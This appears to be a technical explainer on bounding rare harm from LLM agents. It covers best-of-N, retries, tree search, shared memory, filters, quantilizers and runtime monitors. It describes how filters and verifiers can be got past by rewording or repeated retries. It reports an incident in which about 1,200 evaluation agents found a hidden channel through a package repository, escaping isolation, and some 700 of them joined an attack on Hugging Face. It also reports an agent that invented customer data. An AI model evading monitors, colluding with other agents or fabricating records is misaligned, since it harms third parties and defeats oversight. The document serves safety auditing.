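A scorer can be accurate on average and still rank harmful runs too high. Suppose a scorer rates every clean run of the two-action agent correctly but gives every harmful run the top score of 1 instead of the 0 it deserves. Its mean squared error is only about 0.005 because harmful runs are rare. But if no clean run scores 1, the highest-scoring of 100 runs is harmful 39% of the time.

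*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N eventually gets worse as N grows if the scorer is imperfect. In the paper's experiments on school mathematics, choosing among more answers first improved accuracy and then reduced it, although the scores of the chosen answers stayed high. The experiments measured wrong answers, so they don't show how often a scorer would favour harm, but the results do mean that an operator can't assume a larger N is safer.

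An operator may keep running the agent until a check accepts the result, instead of fixing N. Beirami and colleagues show that if the check accepts a fraction w of all runs, each accepted run becomes 1/w times as probable. The probability that the accepted run is harmful is therefore at most p/w. If a check accepts 2% of the two-action agent's runs, this limit is about 25%.

The same limit applies if the operator carries out every attempt, including the rejected ones. It takes 1/w attempts on average to get one that passes, and each attempt is harmful with probability p, so the average number of harmful attempts is p/w. A strict check can therefore be dangerous, because it leads to many more attempts. If the operator makes at most N attempts, the limit Np also applies.

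### Why an average divergence does not bound a rare event

These limits all come from the density ratio, which is how many times more probable a run is under the deployed procedure than under the audited policy. If the density ratio is at most C for every bad run, then adding up the probabilities of all bad runs gives

probability of the bad outcome under the deployed procedure ≤ C × p.

*Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling* (2021) uses the max-divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. It is also the logarithm of the largest factor by which any event's probability can rise, however rare the event is.

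Researchers more often report the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average log density ratio over runs of the deployed procedure. Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. For example, if an agent has two equally probable outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

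Beirami and colleagues suggest that such a bound could help risk-management teams make sure a deployed policy stays close to a safe one. Their suggestion is reasonable for typical behaviour. It can fail badly for rare harm, because an average changes little when rare runs become much more common.

Suppose a procedure raises the probability of an outcome from one in a million to 1% and makes all other runs about 1% less probable. The density ratio for runs with that outcome is 10,000, but the KL divergence is only 0.08. Best-of-4 can have a KL divergence of up to 0.64 but can make the outcome at most four times as probable.

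The table shows what an auditor could conclude about best-of-4 from different measures of how far it departs from the sampled policy, for an outcome with a p of 10^(−6). The middle row uses the density ratio averaged over runs of the deployed procedure, a measure that Huang and colleagues call coverage.

| Known limit | Value for best-of-4 | Highest probability of the outcome that this limit allows |
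|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 4 | 0.0004% |
| Average density ratio | 2.3 | 0.11% |
| KL divergence | 0.64 | 6.3% |

All three limits are correct for the same procedure, but the one from the KL divergence is more than 15,000 times as high as the one from the largest density ratio. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) explains that a KL divergence is useful for this purpose only if it is smaller than −log p, which is 13.8 for p = 10^(−6). A procedure that always produced the bad outcome could have a divergence of 13.8, so an upper limit on the divergence of 13.8 or more would not rule out any probability of that outcome.

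### Choosing at every step

Many agents choose each action from several candidates instead of comparing finished runs. Suppose an agent draws k candidates for each action and uses any rule to pick one. An action with probability q is among the candidates with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is at most kq. The selection can therefore multiply the probability of a run by up to k at each step, and by up to k^T over T steps.

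Suppose harm requires ten particular actions in a row, and each has a probability of 0.25 under the sampled policy. The probability of all ten is 0.25^10, or about one in a million. If the agent generates four whole runs and picks one, the probability that the chosen run causes harm is at most about four in a million.

If the agent instead picks the best of four candidates at each step, the harmful action is among them with probability 1 − 0.75^4, or about 68%. A rule that picks it whenever it appears completes the harmful sequence with probability 0.684^10, or 2.2%. Both procedures generate 40 steps, but harm is almost 6,000 times as likely when the agent chooses at every step.

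If the agent compares whole runs, one run has to contain all ten harmful actions by chance, but if it chooses at every step, it can keep each harmful action as soon as it appears and continue from there. Choosing after each block of several steps gives figures in between.

| Steps between choices | Number of choices | Limit on the factor, 4^(number of choices) | Highest probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
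| 10 (whole runs) | 1 | 4 | 0.0004% |
| 5 | 2 | 16 | 0.0015% |
| 2 | 5 | 1,024 | 0.061% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,048,576 | 2.2% |

The actual factor in the last row is about 23,000, well below 4^10, because four candidates often include the same action more than once. If each harmful action had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.25, the factor would be 3.94 per step, close to the maximum of 4.

Beirami and colleagues describe choosing block by block as a simple form of tree search that in effect compares exponentially many complete answers. But their bound on the KL divergence grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. The bound is 6.4 for ten blocks, each chosen from four candidates. An auditor who knew only this bound could not rule out a 51% probability of harm in the example, although the true maximum is 2.2%.

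The 2.2% figure also depends on a selection rule that favours the harmful action at every step. An agent that picked among its candidates at random would behave exactly like the sampled policy. But a scorer that rewards progress could favour harm without anyone intending it. If the task is to open a locked file, finding a password, logging in as an administrator and switching off a monitor may each score as progress.

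The number of unusual choices needed to cause harm matters more than the length of the run. The two-action agent has to take only one shortcut. If it has four candidates per step and always picks the shortcut when it is among them, its probability of harm rises to 1.97%, just below the 1.98% limit for the best of four whole runs. An auditor can therefore learn a lot by counting the improbable actions that the bad outcome requires.

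### Systematic search

Even when an agent chooses among candidates at every step, chance determines whether a harmful action is among them. The agent can remove this randomness by keeping a list of everything it has not yet tried. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, *Levin tree search*, which uses the policy's probabilities to decide what to try next.

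The search works with sequences of actions. Let d be the number of actions in a sequence and π the probability that the policy would take exactly these actions. The search starts with the empty sequence and repeats two steps:

1. It takes the sequence with the lowest value of d/π from its list and checks whether it reaches the goal.
2. If it does not, the search adds every sequence that continues it by one action to the list.

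One round of these steps is an *expansion*. The theorem states that the search reaches any given sequence within 1 + d/π expansions. (The 2018 version has d + 1 in place of d. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, give the form used here.)

The proof uses the fact that the value d/π can only rise as a sequence gets longer. When the search reaches a target with value c, it has therefore expanded only sequences with values of at most c. These sequences form a tree. Each one lies on the way to some endpoint, so the number of sequences is at most 1 plus the sum of the endpoints' lengths. Each endpoint has d ≤ cπ, and the probabilities of all endpoints add up to at most 1, so the endpoints' lengths add up to at most c. The tree therefore contains at most 1 + c sequences.

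Dividing by probability makes the search try likely sequences first, but probability alone would not be enough. Suppose the agent waits with probability 0.5 and, once it has waited, can only keep waiting. Every longer sequence of waiting also has probability 0.5, so a search that always took the most probable sequence would extend this one forever and never try anything less likely. Including d in the formula lowers the priority of waiting with every step.

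A sequence of ten actions with a probability of 10^(−4) has a value of 10 / 10^(−4) = 100,000, so the search is certain to reach it within 100,001 expansions. Sampling 10,000 runs of ten steps each generates about the same number of steps but has only a 63% chance of producing the sequence. That chance reaches 95% after about 30,000 runs and never reaches 100%.

While searching for its goal, an agent tries every sequence with a lower d/π than the solution, including any that lead to the bad outcome. If it carries out each sequence as it searches, it will carry out the bad ones too. If it only simulates them, it can cause harm only if the first sequence to pass its own check for success is a bad one. This can happen if the check is faulty, for example if the agent can pass a test by deleting it.

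For the two-action agent, a single shortcut has d = 1 and π = 0.001. A search that uses these probabilities will try the shortcut within 1,001 expansions. The theorem assumes a deterministic environment, so here it describes only the order in which the search tries the actions. If the agent tries the shortcut on a real server, the attempt causes harm with probability 0.5.

Sampling can still find harm faster than this search if many different sequences lead to it. Suppose a million sequences of ten actions are harmful, each with a probability of 10^(−8), so that p is 1%. Orseau and colleagues show that sampling takes at most 10/0.01 = 1,000 steps on average to find one. The search theorem's bound is based on the single best sequence, so it guarantees success only within a billion expansions. The danger from search therefore depends on the most probable harmful sequences rather than on the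 total probability p, which describes the danger from sampling.

The theorem gives only the maximum number of expansions a search needs to reach a sequence, so an auditor cannot use it to show that a search with a budget of 10,000 expansions will fail to reach a sequence with a value of 100,000. For example, if an agent always has two equally probable actions, a particular sequence of ten has a value of 10,240, but the search will reach it within 2,047 expansions because there are only 2,047 sequences of up to ten actions.

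Orseau, Hutter and Lelis also proved a lower bound on the number of expansions, but it shrinks as the number of possible actions grows. An LLM's next action can be any of an enormous number of texts, so this bound is practically useless for an agent that searches over all of them.

Other searches can be much faster if they can detect when they are on the right path. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024), the search restarts from promising points instead of always measuring d and π from the beginning. For example, in a tree where each solution takes 100 choices between two actions, 1,000 points at the halfway level might carry a clue, with one of them on the way to the solution. Ordinary Levin tree search may need 2^99 steps, while finding the clues first and restarting from each takes about 1,001 × 2^51, roughly 280 billion times fewer.

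The same effect applies to the ten-step example. If the agent can tell after each action whether it was right, and can go back if it was not, it needs four tries per step on average, or about 40 tries to find a sequence with a probability of one in a million. A small p therefore gives no protection against an agent that can search, get feedback on partial success and undo its mistakes.

### Levin tree search with language models

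*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, January 2026) applied this search to language models. Each step is a *thought*, a short piece of text such as one move in a puzzle. The model proposes up to three thoughts at a time, and the search uses the probabilities the model assigned to them. Other methods often have the model rate each thought, which requires extra queries.

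The model cannot list every possible next thought, so the search covers only a sampled part of the tree. Pendurkar and Sharon prove that the guarantee holds within this part. The search cannot reach a sequence that the model never generates, no matter how many expansions it makes.

This gives the auditor a bound again. With b samples per step, the probability that the sampled tree contains a given sequence of T steps is at most b^T times the sequence's original probability. Summing over all bad sequences, the probability that the tree contains any of them is at most b^T × p, the same limit as for choosing among b candidates at every step. In the ten-step example with three samples per step, the tree contains the harmful sequence only 0.42% of the time. The limit applies only if the search samples each set of continuations once. If it later returns to the same point and draws more samples,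 b grows.

Pendurkar and Sharon tested four small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on logic questions, block stacking and number sorting. They compared the search with depth-first search, which follows the best-looking branch to its end before trying another. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Levin tree search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 70.4% | 49.0% |
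| Stacking blocks, 4 moves | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Stacking blocks, 12 moves | 6.5% | 0% |
| Sorting five numbers | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Levin tree search did at least as well in every comparison of this kind, though depth-first search was slightly ahead at some smaller budgets. These are success rates on puzzles, so they don't directly measure harm. They also fall far short of the certainty that the theorem seems to guarantee, partly because the search stops at the first finished answer, right or wrong. But the experiments show that an operator can add such a search to an existing model without retraining it. An audit of the model's sampled policy would not cover the combined system.

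### Agents that influence one another

All these procedures keep the policy the same. But if agents learn from earlier attempts or read one another's messages, the probability of harm in a later run depends on what happened before, and p describes only an agent that starts with no such information.

Suppose 100 copies of the two-action agent work one after another and keep a shared log. Once one takes the shortcut, every later agent reads about it and takes the shortcut with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001, which raises its probability of harm from 0.498% to 35.7%.

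| 100 runs of the two-action agent | Independent | With a shared log |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one harmful run | 39% | 62% |
| Average number of harmful runs | 0.5 | 13 |

The probability of at least one harmful run is higher than both the result of the formula for independent runs and Np, which is 50%. An auditor who tests one agent at a time with an empty log would measure p correctly but report a bound that is too low.

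For a sound bound, the auditor needs a limit on the probability of harm in a single run that holds whatever the other agents have written. If this limit is p*, the probability of harm in N runs is at most Np*. In the example, p* is 35.7%, so the bound is useless for more than two runs. For an LLM agent, p* is also very hard to establish, since other agents could write almost anything.

Dependence between agents can make it less likely that any of them causes harm. If 100 agents always make the same choices and get the same responses, either all of them cause harm or none do. The probability of at least one harmful run is then 0.498% instead of 39%, and Np is still a valid upper limit. But if one agent wipes its disk, all 100 do, which would almost never happen with independent agents.

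Learning can have a similar effect to a shared log. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023) train a policy on solutions from earlier searches, which makes similar sequences more probable and so quicker to find. After this training, their search solved random Rubik's Cube positions in a few hundred expansions, while earlier machine-learning methods had needed hundreds of thousands. If an agent learns from its successes and some of them involved a harmful action, that action can become common too.

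The clearest evidence that agents can influence one another on a large scale comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 joined the attack.

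An auditor who treated the 1,200 agents as independent trials would estimate a 58% probability that an agent joins, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 61%. That interval would be too narrow, because the agents read the same messages and gave one another tasks. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, METR found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single agent. For estimating how often such an attack would begin, the 700 participants are closer to one observation than to 700.

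METR also reports that the agents together achieved results they could not have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. A test of isolated agents would have missed some of what the group could do. The exact numbers are less certain, because some of the communication is missing from the data and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records.

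The agents communicated through a shared software repository, which they needed to install packages. An auditor therefore can't rely on the operator's statement that the agents are separate. Agents can pass messages through any service that one can change and another can read, such as a cache, a file store or a ticket system.

### Factors and records for each procedure

The factors in the table apply to the sampled policy's per-run probability p, and the result cannot exceed 1. Some designs cap the density ratio in advance, but in other systems the auditor needs the operator's records to check which factor applies.

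| Procedure | Factor by which p may grow | What the operator must log |
|---|---|---|
| N separate runs, all carried out | At most N | Every run, including failed and interrupted ones, and the settings used |
| One of N simulated runs chosen by any rule | At most N | All N candidates, the choice, and any contact with the outside world during the simulation |
| Retries until a check accepts a run | At most 1/w, where w is the share of runs that the check accepts | Every attempt, including rejected ones, and every change to the check |
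| One of k candidates chosen at each of T steps | At most k^T | All candidates and the number of choices in each run |
| Search over b sampled continuations at each of T steps | At most b^T | Every continuation sampled, the length of each branch, and any repeated sampling from the same point |
| Systematic search over all available actions | No limit below 1/p | Every expansion, with the length and probability of its sequence, and any feedback that guides the search |
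| Agents that learn from or write to one another | No limit below 1/p | All messages and shared files, the order of the runs, and every update to memory or model |

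## Restricting the agent so that a bound holds

If an audit doesn't produce an acceptable bound, the operator can restrict the agent. Some restrictions remove dangerous actions or cap how much more probable a run can become. Others compute the risk while the agent works and interrupt the agent when the risk is too high. The auditor then has to find a bound for the restricted agent.

### Removing actions

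A *filter* checks each proposed action before it takes effect and either allows or blocks it. The simplest kind is a permission. If the agent's account has no right to delete files, every command that would delete one fails, however the agent words it.

A *shield* uses a model of the environment to look further ahead. For each action, it computes the lowest probability of harm still achievable after it, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. For the two-action agent, the probability is 0 after proceeding and 0.5 after the shortcut, so the shield blocks the shortcut. Looking ahead matters because blocking the last action before the harm may be too late. A car that can no longer stop in time has no safe action left, so the shield has to block the acceleration that led there.

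If a filter stops every shortcut, the shortcut is no longer in the support, and both p and the worst-case probability are zero.

Now suppose that the filter stops only 99% of shortcuts, and that a blocked step changes nothing. A shortcut gets through with probability 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per step and causes harm half the time, so

p = 0.000005 / (0.0999 + 0.000005) ≈ 0.005%.

Over 10,000 runs, the probability of at least one wiped disk is again about 39%, the same as for 100 runs without the filter.

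This calculation assumes that the agent returns to its usual behaviour after a block. If it tries the shortcut up to ten times in a row, and the filter's errors are independent, one of the attempts gets through with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If it tries until it succeeds, the filter doesn't lower p.

| Filter | What happens after a block | p | Harm in 10,000 runs | Worst-case probability |
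|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.498% | almost 100% | 1 |
| Stops 99% | The agent carries on as usual | 0.005% | 39% | 1 |
| Stops 99% | The agent makes up to ten attempts in a row | 0.048% | 99% | 1 |
| Stops 99% | The agent tries until it gets through | 0.498% | almost 100% | 1 |
| Stops 99% | The run ends | 0.005% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Stops all | Any of these | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ending the run at the first block cuts short about 1% of the sampled policy's runs, but it lowers the worst-case probability from 100% to 0.5%. The 0.5% figure holds only if the filter stops at least 99% of attempts, however they are worded. Many filters always return the same result for the same text, so repeating a blocked command won't get it through, but rewording it might. The figure also no longer holds if the operator restarts ended runs automatically, since that would let the agent retry.

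Filters in use also let some attacks through. Dantas and colleagues describe LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, it cut the attackers' success rate by 90%, to 1.75%.

### Why truncated sampling is not a filter on actions

Many operators discard unlikely tokens before the random draw. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, and *top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Both settings reduce the set of texts the agent can produce, but an agent can often express the same action in many texts, so the action may still be possible after some of them are removed.

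Suppose the two-action agent writes the shortcut as a single token with probability 0.001. Top-p sampling with a limit of 0.95 removes that token, because the token for proceeding reaches the limit alone. If the shortcut instead takes three tokens, each with probability 0.1 where the usual token has probability 0.9, its total probability is still 0.1³ = 0.001. But 0.9 is below the limit, so the program keeps both tokens every time, and p stays at 0.5%.

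Truncation removes an outcome only if it cuts every wording of every action that leads to it. If a harmful command has 1,000 possible wordings and truncation cuts 990 of them, the agent can still write the other ten.

Truncation can even make a harmful text more probable, because the program rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With a top-p limit of 0.9, each surviving token can become up to 1/0.9 times as probable. Over 100 tokens, a text can become up to (1/0.9)^100, or about 38,000, times as probable, so an audit of the full sampled policy does not cover the truncated one.

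### Quantilizers

The operator can filter out dangerous actions only if they know which actions are dangerous. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a restriction that works without this knowledge. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market. If a market crash does not lower its score, an agent that maximises the score may cause one.

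Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution*, which here is the distribution of runs under a policy the auditor has already checked. It ranks the runs by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a total base probability of q. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top tenth of the base distribution.

The proof of its safety cap takes two lines:

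1. The kept runs have a total probability of q, so rescaling them makes each one at most 1/q times as probable as before.
2. Adding up all the bad runs gives: probability of the bad outcome ≤ p/q.

The proof doesn't use the score, so the cap holds even if the scorer gives harmful runs the highest scores. For the two-action agent with q = 0.1, the cap is 5.0%. With q = 0.005, it is almost 100%, and a scorer that ranks wiped disks highest would reach that cap. The fraction q therefore has to be much larger than p to keep the cap low.

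An operator cannot list all possible runs, but can draw 100 simulated runs from the base distribution and pick one of the ten highest-scoring at random. On average, 100p of the runs are bad, and each has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so the probability of harm is at most 10p. Taking the single best run would raise this bound to 100p. The operator also has to rank complete runs, because quantilizing each action separately would multiply the factors from every step together.

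The cap limits good outcomes in the same way. If the base policy solves a task in 1% of runs, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it in at most 10%. A solution that the base policy finds once in a million runs remains very rare, even if the scorer would rate it highly.

This loss is unavoidable if nobody knows which runs are harmful. To keep every possible harm to at most 1/q times its base probability, a selection rule must not raise any run above 1/q times its own base probability. The quantilizer is the rule that gets the highest average score under that constraint. It raises the best run to the limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the method makes sense when a safe policy is easy to specify but the harms of other behaviour are not.

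Finding a safe base policy is the difficult part. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. For example, if scores under the base policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reducing q from 10% to 1% raises the quantilizer's average score from 0.95 to 0.995, but for the two-action agent it also raises the cap on harm from 5% to 50%. The paper also points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build the same restriction into agents it creates. An operator who lets an agent launch others must therefore restrict those separately.

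*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a similar idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in a few states. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If one of 100 states has a wrong reward, the threshold in the theorem is 1 − √(1/100) = 0.9. The agent loses little reward on average if few states have wrong rewards. But it also visits any harmful states before it picks one, so the method protects against scoring errors but not against irreversible harm.

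### Limits on branches and shared memory

The operator can also limit how many times the agent runs. If the total risk must stay below 1%, the two-action agent can run only twice without a filter, but about 200 times with the 99% filter.

If the agent picks among candidates during a run, the number of choices matters most. Suppose p is one in a million and the agent chooses among four candidates each time. Six choices can make the harm at most 4^6 = 4,096 times as probable, which raises the limit on its probability to about 0.4%. A seventh choice raises the limit to about 1.6%. The operator could therefore allow six choices per run and have the agent follow the audited policy the rest of the time.

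Software outside the agent has to enforce such a limit and count every attempt. Otherwise the agent could get around the limit by opening a new session or launching another agent.

The simplest restriction on memory is to start every run from the same saved state. In the example of 100 two-action agents with a shared log, clearing the log before each run reduces the average number of harmful runs from 13 to 0.5. If agents must exchange information, the operator can restrict them to a short list of fixed messages and show each agent only the latest one. The auditor can then test the agent after each message on the list and use the highest resulting p for all runs.

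The operator also has to find unintended channels, such as the package repository that OpenAI's agents used in the Hugging Face attack. Giving each agent a read-only copy of the repository would remove that channel, though agents might find others.

### Monitors that predict a violation

A filter that judges one action at a time can miss risks that build up over many harmless-looking steps. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that puts water on the stove and then leaves to fetch a package. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, and a useful monitor would intervene before the time is up.

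ProbGuard works in five steps:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no statements that describe a state, such as "the stove is on", and marks the unsafe combinations.
2. A program records complete runs and counts how often each state follows another.
3. It turns these counts into a Markov chain. It first adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that a transition missing from the records does not get probability 0.
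4. While the agent is running, the monitor computes the probability that the run will stay safe from the current state on.
5. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0. At a threshold of 0.9, the monitor intervenes when the predicted probability of a violation exceeds 10%.

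| Monitor | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping the agent at 0.5. The agent with warnings completed 80.4% as many tasks as the unmonitored agent, though Dantas and colleagues mistakenly give this figure as its completion rate. But the agent can ignore a warning, so only the version that stops the agent could support a bound.

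In a second test, on a driving simulator without an LLM, the monitor warned before every violation in seven scenarios. The longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. Each check takes about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest warnings would come too late.

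The method has a statistical guarantee, but these experiments do not meet its conditions. With enough recorded runs, the predicted probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues calculate that this takes 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. They used only 30 per scenario or task, which they say was to test whether the monitor is useful with little data. Even with enough runs, an error of 10 percentage points is far too large when the harm is rare. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's future depends only on the current abstract state.

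How well the monitor works depends on the choice of states. The two-action agent has only one working state, so the monitor would compute the same risk, about 0.5%, at every step and would interrupt the agent either always or never.

### Bounding the risk when errors may be linked

A monitor often has to rely on uncertain facts, such as a classifier's estimate that a file contains personal data. Several such facts can be wrong together. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute an upper bound on the risk that holds however the errors are related:

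1. An engineer tests each tool and classifier on known cases and derives a range for the probability of each uncertain fact.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor pauses it and applies fixed rules to the record of the run. For example, a copied file is sensitive if the original was, and a merged file is sensitive if either of its parts was.
3. The monitor computes the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with all the ranges.
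4. If this probability is above a limit, the monitor blocks the action and tells the agent why.

In the paper's example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the redacted file is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the merged file is sensitive with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

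In the worst case, the redaction fails only when file A is sensitive, so the redacted file is sensitive with probability 10%. File B is sensitive only in the other cases, so the total risk is 10% + 20% = 30%. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would stop this one, but would let it through if the risk were calculated assuming independence.

The gap can be much larger. If the agent redacts a file twice, the independence assumption gives a failure probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But a tool that missed a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true figure could still be 10%. Similarly, two stacked 99% filters reduce the two-action agent's p to 0.00005% if their errors are independent, but only to 0.005% if they miss the same shortcuts.

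An exact calculation has to consider every combination of facts, and 40 facts have about a trillion combinations. The monitor therefore uses a faster method that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that this method's result is never below the exact worst case.

They tested it on 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 recorded agent runs. With the limit set at 20%, it blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was above 20%, and no others. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% of these actions in the shell commands and 88% in the agent runs. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

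Assuming independence can also make the estimate too high. If two files are each sensitive with probability 0.2, a file that merges them is sensitive with probability 0.36 under independence, but only 0.2 if the two files are always sensitive together. When the researchers specified that all the input files were positively correlated, 39% of the actions that the independent simulation blocked at the 20% limit were actually below the limit. The new method can use this information, and 2% of the actions it blocked were below the limit.

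These results show that the calculation is accurate, but not how many leaks it would prevent. The researchers generated the classifier ranges and redaction failure rates at random. They also left out every task with more than 12 facts and rules, because they could not compute the exact answer for those.

The guarantee also holds only if attackers cannot make the tools fail more often and the rules correctly describe what each command does. The second condition is hard to meet for an agent that writes its own scripts. In long runs, the bound can rise to 100% even if each risk is small. For example, if an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability is 100%, compared with 64% if the risks are independent.

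The bound covers uncertain facts about one recorded run but not the agent's random choices, so it is not a bound on p. If the limit is 1% per action and a run includes 50 permitted actions, the total risk of that run could reach 50%.

### What enforcement costs

In ProbGuard's household tests, the strictest monitor prevented 38 unsafe runs per 100 but also lost 49 completed tasks. The monitor with warnings prevented about 27 and lost about 12. Solko-Breslin and colleagues define "utility" as the share of blocked actions that should have been blocked, which doesn't show how many tasks the agent could still complete.

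*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent completes a task without breaking a rule, using two small open models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. In the restricted version, the model also acted as a verifier that had the company's rules and could reject an action before it took effect. The table compares this version with an agent that had no verifier.

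| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier at least doubled the number of tokens used and made little difference to either measure, even though Sah and colleagues report that it caught up to 94% of forbidden proposals. At that rate, if errors are independent, an agent that makes 20 forbidden proposals in a run will get at least one past the verifier about 70% of the time.

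The most common violation was inventing data. In one retail task, the customer did not want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent completed the task without knowing who the customer was.

Dantas and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. But the agent that invented John Doe had no verifier, so it was not reacting to a block. Safe completion was also close to zero without a verifier, so blocking cannot be the main reason it was so low. Across the versions with a verifier, the agents completed 18.7% of tasks after a rejection and 21.3% of tasks without any rejections or tool errors. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the main finding as very low because nobody has replicated it.

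After three rejections in a row, the system accepted the agent's last proposal so that the run could continue. This happened in only 28 runs and hardly affected the results. But an agent that proposed the same forbidden action three times in a row would always be allowed to take it, so an auditor could not base a bound on the assumption that this verifier blocks forbidden actions.

Restrictions do not have to make an agent less useful. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which checks each action against the rules as the model writes it and makes the model write a permitted action if it would otherwise break them. In closed domains, all of the agent's actions followed the rules, and it became more useful. Its usefulness may have increased because it gets a permitted action to continue from rather than only a refusal.

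### Routes that enforcement misses

An agent can reach the bad outcome through permitted actions. Suppose again that a bug in the repair script wipes the disk in one in 10,000 careful attempts. Even if a filter stops every shortcut, p is then about 0.1%, and the risk of harm over 1,000 runs is 63%. The operator can reduce this problem by restricting effects instead of commands. For example, a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic stops a data leak whichever program the agent uses. To catch invented identifiers, Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that did not appear earlier in the run's records, but they haven't tested this.

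The recorded runs used to learn a monitor's model may not include the dangerous route. If 1% of runs take that route, there is a 74% chance that 30 recorded runs contain no example of it. Adding 1 to each transition count helps only if the expert listed the transition as possible, and even then the resulting probability is largely arbitrary. With 30 visits to a state with four possible successors, a successor that never appeared gets a probability of 1/34, or 2.9%, whether its true probability is one in a million or 10%. If the agent enters a state that is missing from the model, the safe response is to stop the agent. Once the agent receives warnings, it may also act differently than it did in the recorded runs, which contained none.

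A wrong label on a state can make the computed risk wrong even when the model is accurate. If a sensor reports that the stove is off when it is on, the monitor computes the risk for the wrong state. Rounding can also produce wrong labels. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a classifier gives two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing confidential information. A monitor that rounds at 0.5 labels both as harmless, although the probability that at least one is confidential is 59% if they are independent and could be as high as 70%. The auditor can estimate how often labels are wrong by comparing the labels with recorded states that people have checked. If the filter misses a dangerous action whenever the label is wrong, the auditor must assume that the share of dangerous actions that get through is as high as the upper limit on that error rate.
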